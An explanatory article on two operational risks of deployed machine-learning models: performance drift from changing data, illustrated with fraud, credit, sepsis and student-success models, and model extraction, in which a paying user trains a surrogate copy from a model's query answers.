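# Model Drift and Model Stealing as Operational Risks of Deployed Machine-Learning Systems

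## Why a model carries new risks once it is in use

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function that developers fit to examples, rather than a set of rules that a programmer writes out. Banks use such models to spot fraudulent payments, lenders to judge credit risk, and hospitals to support decisions about patients. Developers do most of their testing before release, but two problems start only afterwards. The first is model drift, in which the model's answers get worse because the world that supplies its inputs changes while the model stays the same. The second is model extraction, or model stealing, in which someone allowed to send inputs to the model collects its answers and trains a copy on them.

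Model drift and model stealing can both happen to a bank's fraud classifier, a model that sorts payments into fraudulent and genuine. The bank and figures below are imaginary.

### From training to release

The bank starts with two years of past card payments. For each payment it has the inputs (amount, merchant, country, hour) and the ground-truth label, which is the correct answer, fraud or genuine, as established by investigators and cardholders' complaints. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the function, until its answers on these examples match the labels as closely as possible. In the simplest classifiers each parameter is a weight on one input, so a positive weight on "merchant abroad" moves the model's answer towards fraud. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, and few of them are that easy to interpret.

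For each payment, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible outcome. Suppose the logit is 2 for fraud and 0 for genuine. A standard formula raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives output probabilities of 0.88 for fraud (7.39/8.39) and 0.12 for genuine. The loss measures how wrong the output was, and is usually minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Here the loss is 0.13 if the payment was fraud and 2.13 if it was genuine. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss. A language model also computes logits, one for every word or word fragment that could come next.

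Before release, the bank tests the model on held-out data, which are payments it kept out of training. These come from the same two years and the same customers as the training data, so the test measures only how well the model handles new cases from the same distribution. A distribution is the pattern of how often each kind of case occurs, such as the share of payments under €20 or the share of foreign payments at night that are fraudulent. Next year's payments may follow a different distribution, so a test on past payments cannot show with certainty how well the model will handle them.

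Then the model goes into service, usually with its parameters fixed. The bank's own payment system sends it new payments, and so do some online shops that buy the bank's fraud scores. Both use a query interface (API), which accepts inputs and returns outputs without showing the parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes cloud platforms that rent out models this way, typically charging by the query.

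### What counts as a good answer

Suppose the bank tests its classifier on 10,000 payments, of which 400 are fraudulent. The model flags 500, and 300 of those are fraud. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraud, is 60%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of genuine payments that it wrongly flags, is 200 out of 9,600, or about 2%. Its accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 97%, but a model that never flagged anything would score 96%. Fraud researchers therefore often report F1, a kind of average of precision and recall that is high only when both are high, and which is 0.67 here.

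A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that about one in five payments scored 0.2 turns out to be fraudulent. The bank needs calibrated scores to decide whether a manual check is worth its cost. A 0.2 chance of losing €500 is an expected loss of €100, which justifies a €10 check. If only one in a hundred payments scored 0.2 is fraudulent, the expected loss is €5, and the check wastes an investigator's time and annoys a customer. A model can be poorly calibrated and still rank payments perfectly from most to least suspicious. The framework in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) therefore splits reliability into discrimination (telling the classes apart) and calibration, and tracks both over time.

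### Model drift

Six months after release, fraudsters have learned that the bank's classifier reacts to large foreign purchases, and they have switched to small domestic ones. In another batch of 10,000 payments, again with 400 frauds, the model now flags 400 payments, 200 of them correctly. Recall has dropped from 75% to 50% and precision from 60% to 50%. Accuracy has only dropped from 97% to 96%, the score a model would get by flagging nothing, so a manager who watches accuracy alone would hardly notice the change.

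Tax, de Vries and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, describe drift from inside the travel site Booking.com. When the system blocks fraudsters, they modify their attacks until one gets through, so the data shifts almost constantly. Genuine customers also act differently as the seasons change, during events such as the COVID-19 pandemic, and after the company redesigns its website. Changes to other models are a less obvious source of drift. If a company improves the classifier that guards its login page, the fraudsters who still reach the payment page will differ from those the payment classifier was trained on.

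Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Model drift is the resulting fall in the model's performance over time, though other faults can occasionally cause such a fall. Distribution shift has several formal types, depending on whether the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them has changed.

A large shift in a model's inputs does not always damage its performance. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, Ozechi (2026) trained a fraud detector on the earliest 60% of transactions in a public dataset and ran it unchanged on four later periods. More than half of the input features had shifted significantly in every period. The detector, which looks for unusual payments without using fraud labels, fell from an F1 of 0.27 to 0.20. A second model, trained with the labels, showed no statistically significant drop on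 the same payments. Ozechi scored the second model by ROC-AUC rather than F1, so the two results are not strictly comparable.

In *Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026), a fraud model's average precision, a summary of its precision across all levels of recall, fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 on a later period. Fraud had become rarer by then, which lowers average precision by itself. But the model's ROC-AUC also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen fraudulent payment above a randomly chosen genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Unlike precision and F1, it does not change just because fraud becomes rarer, so the model had also become worse at ranking payments.

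Sources use the terms for drift inconsistently. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* reserves "model drift" for a decline in performance caused by changed data. Ozechi uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs. Tax and colleagues use "concept drift" for every kind of change in the data, and *Dataset shift quantification for credit card fraud detection* (2019), a study of Belgian card payments, uses both "concept drift" and "dataset shift". Readers who see "we detected drift" should therefore check whether the model's answers got worse or only its inputs changed.

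### Model extraction

Suppose a rival of the bank opens an account as an online shop. It sends 50,000 payments to the query interface, some real and some made up, and stores the probabilities that come back. It then trains its own classifier to reproduce them. The rival now has a substitute for the labels that took the bank two years and a good deal of lost money to gather, and it paid only for the queries.

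Model extraction is the rebuilding of a model, or of its useful behaviour, from its answers. The copy is called a surrogate model. According to *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data, the attack does not require the original model's weights, architecture, training set or loss function. It needs an interface that accepts repeated queries and gives answers specific enough to learn from. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers reconstructed financial prediction and risk-assessment models through systematic queries.

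A surrogate is usually judged by its fidelity, which is how often it gives the same answer as the original, right or wrong. If the rival's copy agrees with the bank's model on 95 payments in 100, including frauds that both miss, its fidelity is 95%. Perfect agreement is generally out of reach, though Zhao and colleagues describe attacks that solve for the parameters of a linear classifier exactly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) therefore go too far for the simplest models when they write, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards agency NIST, that exact extraction is impossible. They add that an attacker can instead build a different model that performs about as well.

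The rival's training procedure is a common one called distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The bank might do this itself, using a large, slow teacher to score millions of payments and then training a small student on those scores so that it can score a payment while the customer waits at the till. The student learns more from probabilities than from verdicts alone, because 0.55 and 0.99 both mean "fraud" but only 0.55 marks a borderline case.

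The rival's version counts as extraction because the rival lacks the owner's permission. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) instead distinguishes extraction from traditional distillation by access. It says that distillation requires the teacher's parameters, while extraction works from inputs and outputs alone. But an owner can also distil its own model from outputs alone, so access does not separate honest from dishonest copying. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also based the distinction on permission. They called distillation a legitimate technique and objected to coordinated extraction and the misuse of accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

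The rival could also have broken into the bank's servers and taken the file that holds the parameters. OWASP, a non-profit body that publishes security guidance, treats this as a different attack. It lists copying a model from collected inputs and outputs under *Input threats*, and breaking into a live system to take the parameters under *Runtime conventional security threats*. A stolen file can give the thief an exact copy, while a surrogate is normally an approximation. Encryption and access control protect the file, but they do not stop a paying customer from extracting a surrogate through queries that the interface exists to answer.

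A side-channel attack infers facts about a model from signals such as its power consumption or response time. Vassilev and colleagues classify this as extraction, whereas OWASP groups it with break-ins. OWASP's grouping is clearer because the attacker observes the hardware's behaviour rather than the model's answers.

Model theft harms the owner beyond lost sales. *Model Extraction*, a short guide from the US research institute RAND, describes how attackers can safely search a stolen model for weaknesses before they attack the original. OWASP makes the same point about evasion, the crafting of inputs that a model misjudges, because a private copy has no rate limits or alarms to stop attackers from testing. Fraudsters already adapt to the bank's classifier by trial and error, but each failed attempt gets a card or account blocked. With a copy, they could test without those losses, so theft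 would probably make the bank's classifier drift faster.

### Why the two belong together

Drift and extraction both begin after release, when the model meets inputs that its developers did not choose. Neither interrupts the service. A drifted classifier still returns a number between 0 and 1 as quickly as it did on its first day, and an extractor receives ordinary answers and pays for them. No error message appears, so the evidence has to come from the record of what went in and what came out. (The EU's AI Act has its own term for a provider's duty to collect performance data after release, post-market monitoring.)

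Drift and model stealing can look alike in that record. OWASP suggests detecting extraction by looking for intensive use that covers a wide range of inputs, including abnormal ones, but it notes that such use may be innocent. Unfamiliar inputs are also the first visible sign of distribution shift, and Tax and colleagues expect a burst of them whenever a company changes its own website. Suppose one shop triples its queries to the bank in a week, and many of the payments are unlike anything in the training data. The shop may have found new customers, in which case the bank should consider retraining the model on their payments. Or the account may belong to the rival, in which case the bank should close it, because retraining would feed invented payments into the classifier. The bank can check whether the payments went through, since invented ones never do, but a rival that sends only real payments,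 as any working shop can, would pass this check.

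## How changing data lowers a model's performance

The bank's fraud classifier gives the same answer to the same input on its first day and its last. Its performance can therefore fall only if different inputs arrive or if the right answers to them change. To tell these apart, write x for everything the classifier receives about a payment, y for the ground-truth label, f for the trained model and ℓ for its loss on one payment. The expected loss at time t is the average over all the payments that might arrive, with each combination of payment and label counted by its probability:

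Lₜ = Σ Pₜ(x, y) · ℓ(f(x), y)

Only the probability Pₜ changes over time, and it splits into two factors in two ways:

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x)

Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(y) · Pₜ(x | y)

The first line multiplies how common a kind of payment is by the chance that such a payment is fraud (or genuine). The second multiplies how common fraud is by the share of frauds that look like this payment. In covariate shift, P(x) changes and P(y | x) does not. In label shift, P(y) changes and P(x | y) does not. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes. *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how the performance of different neural network designs changes over time, uses the same three types but counts any change in P(y) as label shift, even if P(x | y) also changes.

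### Covariate shift and importance weighting

Write R(x) for the model's average loss on payments of kind x. It depends on the model and on P(y | x). Covariate shift changes neither, so the whole change in loss comes from the mix of payments:

Lₜ − L₀ = Σ [Pₜ(x) − P₀(x)] · R(x)

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of domestic payments and 9% of foreign ones. If one payment in ten is foreign, its overall error rate is 1.8%. That rate rises to 3.4% if foreign payments grow to three in ten, and falls to 1.4% if they shrink to one in twenty. So covariate shift harms a fixed model when traffic moves towards inputs it handles badly. The error rate falls when traffic moves the other way, and stays the same when traffic moves between inputs with equal error rates. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, separate deteriorating from non-deteriorating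 shifts and try to raise an alarm only for deteriorating ones.

A higher error rate does not prove that a better model exists. If the model makes errors on foreign payments because the bank cannot tell whether a customer is travelling, 9% may be the lowest error rate that any model could reach with these inputs. If it makes them because the training data held few foreign payments, more examples should help.

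When only the mix has changed, the bank can calculate the new loss from old payments whose labels it already knows. It weights each old payment by how much more common that kind of payment has become:

Lₜ = Σ P₀(x) · w(x) · R(x), where w(x) = Pₜ(x) / P₀(x)

This method is called importance weighting. Suppose 1,000 old payments include 100 foreign ones, with 9 errors, and 900 domestic ones, also with 9 errors. Foreign payments have since grown from 10% to 30% of traffic, so each gets a weight of 3. Domestic payments have fallen from 90% to 70%, so each gets a weight of 7/9. The weighted errors total 27 + 7 = 34 per 1,000, which is the 3.4% found above, and the bank needed no new labels. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026), a paper on validating credit-risk models, describes the same weights, applied to the training examples, as the standard remedy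 for covariate shift and credits them to Shimodaira (2000).

The identity fails if P(y | x) has changed, because the model's error rate on old payments may then differ from its error rate on similar payments today. It also fails for inputs that never occurred in training. Suppose a new phone wallet accounts for 5% of this year's payments and none of the old ones. Computing a weight for these payments would require dividing by zero, and the old payments can't be used to estimate their error rate. If the error rate on the other 95% is 3.4%, they contribute 3.2 percentage points to the overall rate. The wallet payments could add 0 to 5 points, so the overall rate is between 3.2% and 8.2%.

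Rare inputs cause a milder version of the same problem. A wallet that made up 0.2% of old payments and 10% of new ones gets a weight of 50, so two in every 1,000 old payments account for a tenth of the estimate. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) capped their weights at 5 in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. This cap steadies the estimate, but it would count the wallet at roughly a tenth of its share of new payments.

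### Label shift

Label shift applies best when the outcome causes the inputs, as an infection causes symptoms. For example, a hospital model might flag patients who probably have a certain infection. Its sensitivity (recall) is 80%, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly does not flag, is 90%. Each is an average within one outcome group, so both depend on P(x | y) and don't change when only the frequency of infection changes. As the epidemic fades, prevalence, the share of patients who are infected, falls from 10% to 2%.

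| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Infected | 100 | 20 |
| Infected and flagged | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 98 |
| Precision | 80 of 170 = 47% | 16 of 114 = 14% |
| Accuracy | 890 of 1,000 = 89.0% | 898 of 1,000 = 89.8% |

Accuracy rises because the model does better on healthy patients than on infected ones, and there are now more healthy patients. If the loss counts every error equally, the expected loss falls too. But a nurse who follows up the flags used to find about one false alarm for each real case and now finds six. Whether label shift has harmed this model depends on whether the hospital cares about overall accuracy or about how often a flag is correct.

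The model's probabilities also become too high. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of infection are proportional to the odds in the population, which have fallen from 1 to 9 to 1 to 49. A patient who scored 0.5 when the model was well calibrated now has a true probability of about 0.16. Every patient's odds fall by the same factor, so their ranking does not change, and a hospital that knows the new prevalence can calculate the corrected scores.

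The fraud detector that Ozechi trained with labels kept a steady ROC-AUC, but its precision could still have fallen, because the fraud rate dropped from 4.32% in the first later period to 3.49% in the second. Ozechi infers that the relation between inputs and fraud was stable, but adds that stable performance alone cannot rule out concept shift.

Label shift also changes P(y | x). When a disease becomes rarer, for example, a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to be infected. On the usual definitions, label shift is therefore also concept shift. Studies that classify every change as either a change in the inputs or a change in the outcome given the inputs attribute most of the effect of label shift to the second.

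### Concept shift

If the mix of payments stays the same, a change in P(y | x) alters the loss by

Lₜ − L₀ = Σ P(x) · [Rₜ(x) − R₀(x)]

Suppose 6,000 of every 10,000 payments are small and domestic, and the bank's model approves them all. After fraudsters adapt, 200 of these payments are fraudulent instead of 60, so the model's error rate on them rises from 1% to 3.3%. Changing data can also make the model more accurate. If 60% of the large foreign payments it flags used to be fraudulent and 90% are now, its flags have become more reliable even though the model hasn't changed.

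Concept shift need not change the decision boundary, the line at which the best verdict flips, although *Drift Happens* says it does. With a 3.3% chance of fraud, the small domestic payments are still far more likely to be genuine than fraudulent, so a newly trained model that flags only probable fraud would pass them, just as the old one does. The verdict flips only for a bank with a lower threshold, such as one that checks every payment with more than a 2% chance of fraud.

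The three types usually occur together. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) states that shift over time involves all three at once, although its formal definition joins the conditions with "or", so any one is enough.

### Dividing a measured drop

With enough labelled cases from both periods, an owner can estimate how much of a drop comes from each factor. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives the example of a model trained on data from West Virginia to predict whether people have jobs, which was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland.

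The difficulty is that nobody can compare how the same kind of person fares in both states if that kind of person lives in only one. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a shared population S, which gives most weight to people common in both places. To find them, they train a second classifier to guess which state a person comes from. The people it cannot place confidently are the shared ones. With P for West Virginia, Q for Maryland and R for the average loss on each kind of person, the drop splits into three parts:

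L(Q) − L(P) = [average of R(P) over S − average of R(P) over P] + [average of R(Q) − R(P) over S] + [average of R(Q) over Q − average of R(Q) over S]

A large first bracket means that Maryland has more of the kinds of people for whom the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and reweighting the old data may be enough. A large middle bracket means that similar people have different chances of a job in the two states, so the owner needs Maryland labels or additional inputs. The last bracket covers people who were rare or absent in the training data, and the owner needs to collect data on them. Replacing x with y in the same procedure tests for label shift.

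### Where shifts come from

The simplest cause is a change in who uses the system. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* describes a large US e-commerce company that used a model to predict churn (which customers would leave). Some months later, once the company could see who had left, it found that the model did much worse on customers who had joined after a marketing campaign. The analysis found covariate shift, among other changes, so the company's own campaign had caused part of the problem.

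The mix of inputs changes predictably with the seasons. If a fraud model is trained on two full years of data, that data includes two Decembers, so it covers most of the kinds of payment that December brings. A model trained only on data from January to June has no December examples, and importance weighting cannot supply them. Shocks are harder to anticipate. Leest and colleagues followed a churn model for a music-streaming service over twelve weeks of public data, and in the eighth week its performance dropped sharply as the churn rate nearly doubled from one week to the next. They did not establish why, and their method, which reweights older labelled data, missed the drop.

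Data can also change because people want a particular answer from the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that applicants may change their finances to suit a credit model until it no longer works. The effect depends on what they change. Someone who pays off a debt may become a safer borrower, so low debt can still predict repayment. Someone who moves the debt to a relative for a week looks the same to the model but is as risky as before. If enough applicants do this, low recorded debt becomes a weaker predictor of repayment, which is concept shift. Fraudsters who copy ordinary payments have the same effect on a bank's fraud classifier, and the overall fraud rate may not change.

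### When the model's decisions change the data

A model can also shift its own data without anyone trying to fool it. In the standard example, from Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues' *Performative Prediction* (2020), a bank predicts that an applicant may default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. Predictions can also defeat themselves, as when drivers hear that a road is clear and fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review with the same main title, trace the idea of performative prediction to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself.

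Perdomo and colleagues let the data distribution depend on the model. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters θ is in use. The goal is to minimise the performative risk, PR(θ), which is the model's expected loss on D(θ). Ordinary training instead minimises the loss on data gathered before the model existed.

They work through a small case with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic fits a lender with two groups of applicants. Without the model, 70% of group A and 30% of group B default, which is unrealistically high but keeps the sums easy. The lender sets interest rates by predicted risk, and for each percentage point a prediction is above or below 50%, the group's real default rate moves a fifth of a point in the same direction. A model trained on the old data predicts 70% and 30%. Both predictions are 20 points from 50%, so they move the real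 default rates by 4 points, to 74% and 26%, and the model's predictions are wrong as soon as the lender uses them.

If the lender predicts 75% and 25% instead, the real rates match the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because it is the best model for the data it produces. Repeated retraining can reach this point under certain conditions. But a model that predicts 83% and 17% has a lower average squared error, 0.183 against 0.188, even though the real rates are then 77% and 23%. Its error is lower because it drives more of group A into default and more of group B away from it, and lopsided outcomes are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A lender who judged models only by their error after release would have a reason to prefer the one that harms group A most.

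Replacing the model can itself cause a shift. Under a more lenient model, some people who used to look risky would get cheaper loans, and *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) notes that some of them would then repay. The relation between applicants' features and repayment would appear to have changed because the interest rate had changed. A lender that tests the new model on loans made under the old, stricter one will therefore overestimate defaults under the new one.

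### Faults in the data pipeline

A model gets its inputs from a pipeline, the software that gathers records from several tables and computes those inputs. Leest and colleagues distinguish the true value x from the recorded value x*. A fault in the pipeline changes x* even if customers behave as before.

Suppose a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, and recorded listening falls. Subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. Or the join that matches each user to the right rows in another table may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros, in which case departures won't rise. The input data look the same in both cases, but the first may call for retraining or recalibration and the second for a pipeline repair. If the company retrained the model after a failed join, the model would learn that zero activity means little, and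 its predictions would be wrong again once an engineer fixed the join.

An invented example shows why the fault looks like concept shift. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 users have stopped listening and half of them will leave, while 5% of the 9,000 active users will leave. The join then fails for a random half of all users, so the 1,000 inactive users and 4,500 of the active ones show zero activity. Of these 5,500 users, 725 will leave. The chance of leaving for a user with zero recorded activity has dropped from 50% to 13%, although no user's behaviour has changed. Importance weighting would raise the weight of the zero-activity users in the old labelled data from 10% to 55% of the total, but would still assume that half of them leave.

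Leest and colleagues measured this error in a simulation by estimating a churn model's F1 without new labels. When they made the population less active, the estimate from importance weighting was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that nothing had changed. When they instead introduced a pipeline fault by breaking the join, importance weighting was off by 0.16, which was worse than the 0.09 for assuming no change. A second method, which treats the shift as a recording fault, had an error of 0.05 on the broken join and 0.41 on the real change in behaviour.

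They also simulate a single missing field, activity figures that stop refreshing, delayed event data, and a software update that changes the units of money. The size of a fault did not reliably predict its effect. In the sixth week of the churn example, a join failed for a substantial share of users, but repairing it would have helped little. A changed mapping of payment types was doing more damage. By the twelfth week, refreshing the stale activity figures would have lowered F1, because recall would have fallen by more than precision rose. The data were real but the faults were artificial, and in the main experiments they assumed that someone had already identified each fault.

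Methods that identify concept shift by elimination can mistake pipeline faults for it. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* first tests whether a changed mix of customers explains a credit model's loss of discriminatory power, then whether covariate shift does. It attributes the remaining loss to the model itself, which is consistent with concept shift, but that remainder would also include any loss caused by a failed join.

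### Which type does the most damage

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough comparison on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like the bank's payments) in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*. They trained models on US census and traffic data from one place or year, tested them on another, and divided each drop in accuracy with the method of Cai and colleagues. They looked at 169 pairs of training and test data in which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, and in 87% of them a change in P(y | x) accounted for over half of the drop (they give 80% in their introduction).

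They suspect that missing inputs are the main reason. If z is something relevant that the model never receives, then

P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

so a change in how common z is looks like a change in the rule connecting x to y. A model that predicted whether Californians earned over $50,000 lost 10.3 points of accuracy in Puerto Rico, and 89% of that loss came from P(y | x). The gap was widest among college-educated people in fields such as management and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that language mattered, went back to the census for data on English proficiency, and added it as an input. The loss shrank to 2.1 points. Adding the same input did not significantly help the California model in South Dakota, so the missing input in one place may be irrelevant in another.

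Nearly all these comparisons are between places, while model drift happens over time. Where Liu and colleagues did compare years, changes in the inputs mattered more than changes in P(y | x). A model trained on New Yorkers in 2010 to predict who had public health insurance lost 6.4 points by 2017, and only 13% of the loss came from P(y | x). Four tests on later years in New York and California showed drops of more than 5 points, and a changed mix of inputs caused most of the drop in all four. The same was true of most of the notable drops for accident-severity models trained in three of four states, so moving a model to another place does not always bring concept shift. Ozechi's fraud data are at least consistent with the results over time, since the inputs shifted while the labelled model held up.

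Four tests from one survey are weak evidence about drift in general, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they covered only economic and transport data. Later work has mostly added comparisons between places. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) extends the comparison to 7,650 pairs, all of them between places. According to both papers, changes in the inputs probably matter more for images and text, since a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. A row in a bank's payment table contains much less, and some of what it leaves out, such as whether the cardholder is on holiday, changes from month to month.

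## How much deployed models have declined

The best-known figure for model drift, that 91% of machine-learning models get worse with time, comes from an experiment in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022). It describes that experiment rather than models in general. Blog posts have spread the figure widely, including *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023) by NannyML, a company that makes monitoring software.

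### What the 91% counts

Vela and colleagues collected 32 datasets, each spanning several years. Fifteen covered flight delays at US airports, eleven covered stock prices, four covered waiting times at outpatient clinics, and two covered the temperature and humidity in Basel. They fitted four standard kinds of model to each dataset, giving 128 dataset-model pairs, and simulated 20,000 deployments for each pair. Each simulation trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it at a random age, meaning the time since training. They then divided the squared error at that age by the squared error at training time, so a ratio of 2 means that the error has doubled.

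"Temporal quality degradation in AI models" reports degradation in 91% of its 128 model-dataset pairs (116 or 117). It never states how far a model's error had to rise relative to its starting value, or for how long, before a pair counted as degraded. Elsewhere, the paper calls a model accurate while its error stays below double the starting value, but it doesn't say that the 91% rests on this test. Some of its examples of degradation are models whose typical error stayed low while the gap between good and bad cases widened.

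None of these models was in use, and 26 of the 32 datasets came from airports and the stock market. All 128 pairs predicted a quantity, such as minutes of delay, so the experiment included no classifiers like the bank's fraud model. The models were also never retrained. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a guide for hospital laboratories, therefore warns that the 91% figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

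The experiment is better evidence that the choice of model matters. On the Basel weather data, a linear model stayed accurate for years while a neural network broke down after about one. A fixed model's expected loss cannot change unless the distribution of its data does, so Vela and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from changes in the data. They had excluded only datasets with abrupt changes, so slower shifts remained, and some models cope with those better than others. For example, a linear model can predict a stock price higher than any it was trained on, but a random forest cannot, because it averages values from its training data.

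### A recall of 0.99 that was never real

Siberian Federal University's Pythia service warns staff which students are likely to fail a course. *Model Drift in Deployed Machine Learning Models for Predicting Learning Success* (Kustitskaya, Esin and Noskov, 2025) tracks Pythia's models after release. One model, which predicts failure in the autumn semester from students' clicks and marks on the university's online courses, had a recall of 0.991 on data from 2022, 0.58 in autumn 2023 and 0.689 in autumn 2024.

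The 0.991 came from cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train a model on four-fifths of a dataset and test it on the remaining fifth. All the data came from 2022. Kustitskaya and colleagues concluded that the model was overfitted, meaning it had picked up details peculiar to that year's data. One possible cause is that the service makes a new prediction for each student every week. Unless the developers kept all of a student's weeks in the same fifth, the model could have matched test records to the same student's training records. The partial recovery in 2024 also fits overfitting better than steady ageing of the model.

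A second Pythia model uses information that changes more slowly, such as age, field of study and past grades. Its weighted F-score (a variant of F1) started at a modest 0.741 and declined only slightly between 2022 and 2024. The model predicts badly for first-year students in their first semester, with F-scores 16% to 20% below those of older students, because they have no past university grades. This weakness is not drift, since the model had it from the start.

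Complex models may also decline more. *Concept Drift Detection for Knowledge Tracing* tracked four models of how school pupils learn and found significant declines over five school years, with larger declines in the more sophisticated models.

### Sepsis models and a change of diagnosis codes

Many hospitals use software that tries to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Yang, Karstens and colleagues could not get the commercial models, so for *AI Gone Astray* (2022) they built their own from the inputs that two suppliers, Epic and Dascena, are known to use. They trained these models on intensive-care patients treated at a Boston hospital in 2008–2010 and tested them on later patients there. The table gives the ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

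| Model | 2008–10 | 2011–13 | 2014–16 | 2017–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, Epic inputs | 0.729 | 0.723 | 0.578 | 0.525 |
| Neural network, Epic inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.716 | 0.731 | 0.721 | 0.671 |
| Neural network, Dascena inputs | 0.723 | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.707 |
| Logistic regression, Epic inputs | 0.706 | 0.701 | 0.679 | 0.626 |
| Logistic regression, Epic inputs without diagnosis codes | 0.715 | 0.702 | 0.692 | 0.633 |

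The first network ended up barely better than guessing because the hospital switched to new diagnosis codes, ICD-10, in October 2015, and a model trained on the old codes could not use the new ones. Without the codes, the network lost only 0.045 over the decade. The codes had hardly helped anyway, since networks trained and tested on all the years together scored 0.787 with them and 0.783 without. The simpler logistic regression lost 0.08 with or without the codes. Doctors had also begun to take fewer samples early in a patient's stay, which delayed the recorded onset of sepsis. Yang and colleagues point out that they did not measure the commercial products and that a hospital might have retrained its model.

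*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* reports such a decline in numbers of patients. It tested a sepsis model trained on 2008–2010 admissions on patients admitted in 2017–2019. Among 100 typical patients from the later period, 11 of whom would develop sepsis, the model missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms compared with its performance in the earlier period.

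*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted the alerts from Epic's commercial sepsis model around the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. From the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case to the third week after it, the share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not measure accuracy, however, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker on average.

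A poor result in the field also doesn't prove a decline. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts an outside evaluation of the first Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays, which found a ROC-AUC of 0.63 and a recall of 33%. The evaluation had no earlier measurement from the same hospital to compare against, so the model may never have worked better there. Version 2 did better in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, with ROC-AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across four US health systems. But the spread between sites is as large as many of the declines other studies report over a decade.

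### When the outcome becomes rarer

The largest study of a deployed model covers a score that the US Veterans Health Administration calculates every week for more than five million patients. The score estimates each patient's chance of dying or being hospitalized within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, recalculated it for 2016 to 2020 with the original formula. They found no significant drift up to 2018, but by the end of 2020 the precision of the high-risk flag had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, and there were about 18,000 more false positives.

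Most of that fall came from label shift. The flag always marks the top tenth of patients, however many later fall ill, and the share of patients who died or went into hospital had dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. If the model had kept its 2016 recall and false positive rate, this drop alone would have cut its precision to 14.9%. Recall was 48% in both years. Kolla and colleagues found that many inputs had shifted during the pandemic, but retraining the model without them did not reduce the drift, as one would expect if rarer outcomes caused it.

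### Calibration slips before ranking

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months without any change to the models. Calibration changed earlier and more consistently than the systems' ability to rank patients. The calibration slope is 1 when predicted risks match real ones, and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low. The sepsis system's slope fell from 0.99 before release to 0.86 in its first six months and 0.69 after that, while its ROC-AUC, which measures ranking, went from 0.80 to 0.79 and then 0.75. The slope fell in the other three systems too, though in the one that reads scans, ranking declined more than calibration. Loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients, but this doesn't show that the inputs caused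 it. The systems are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check them.

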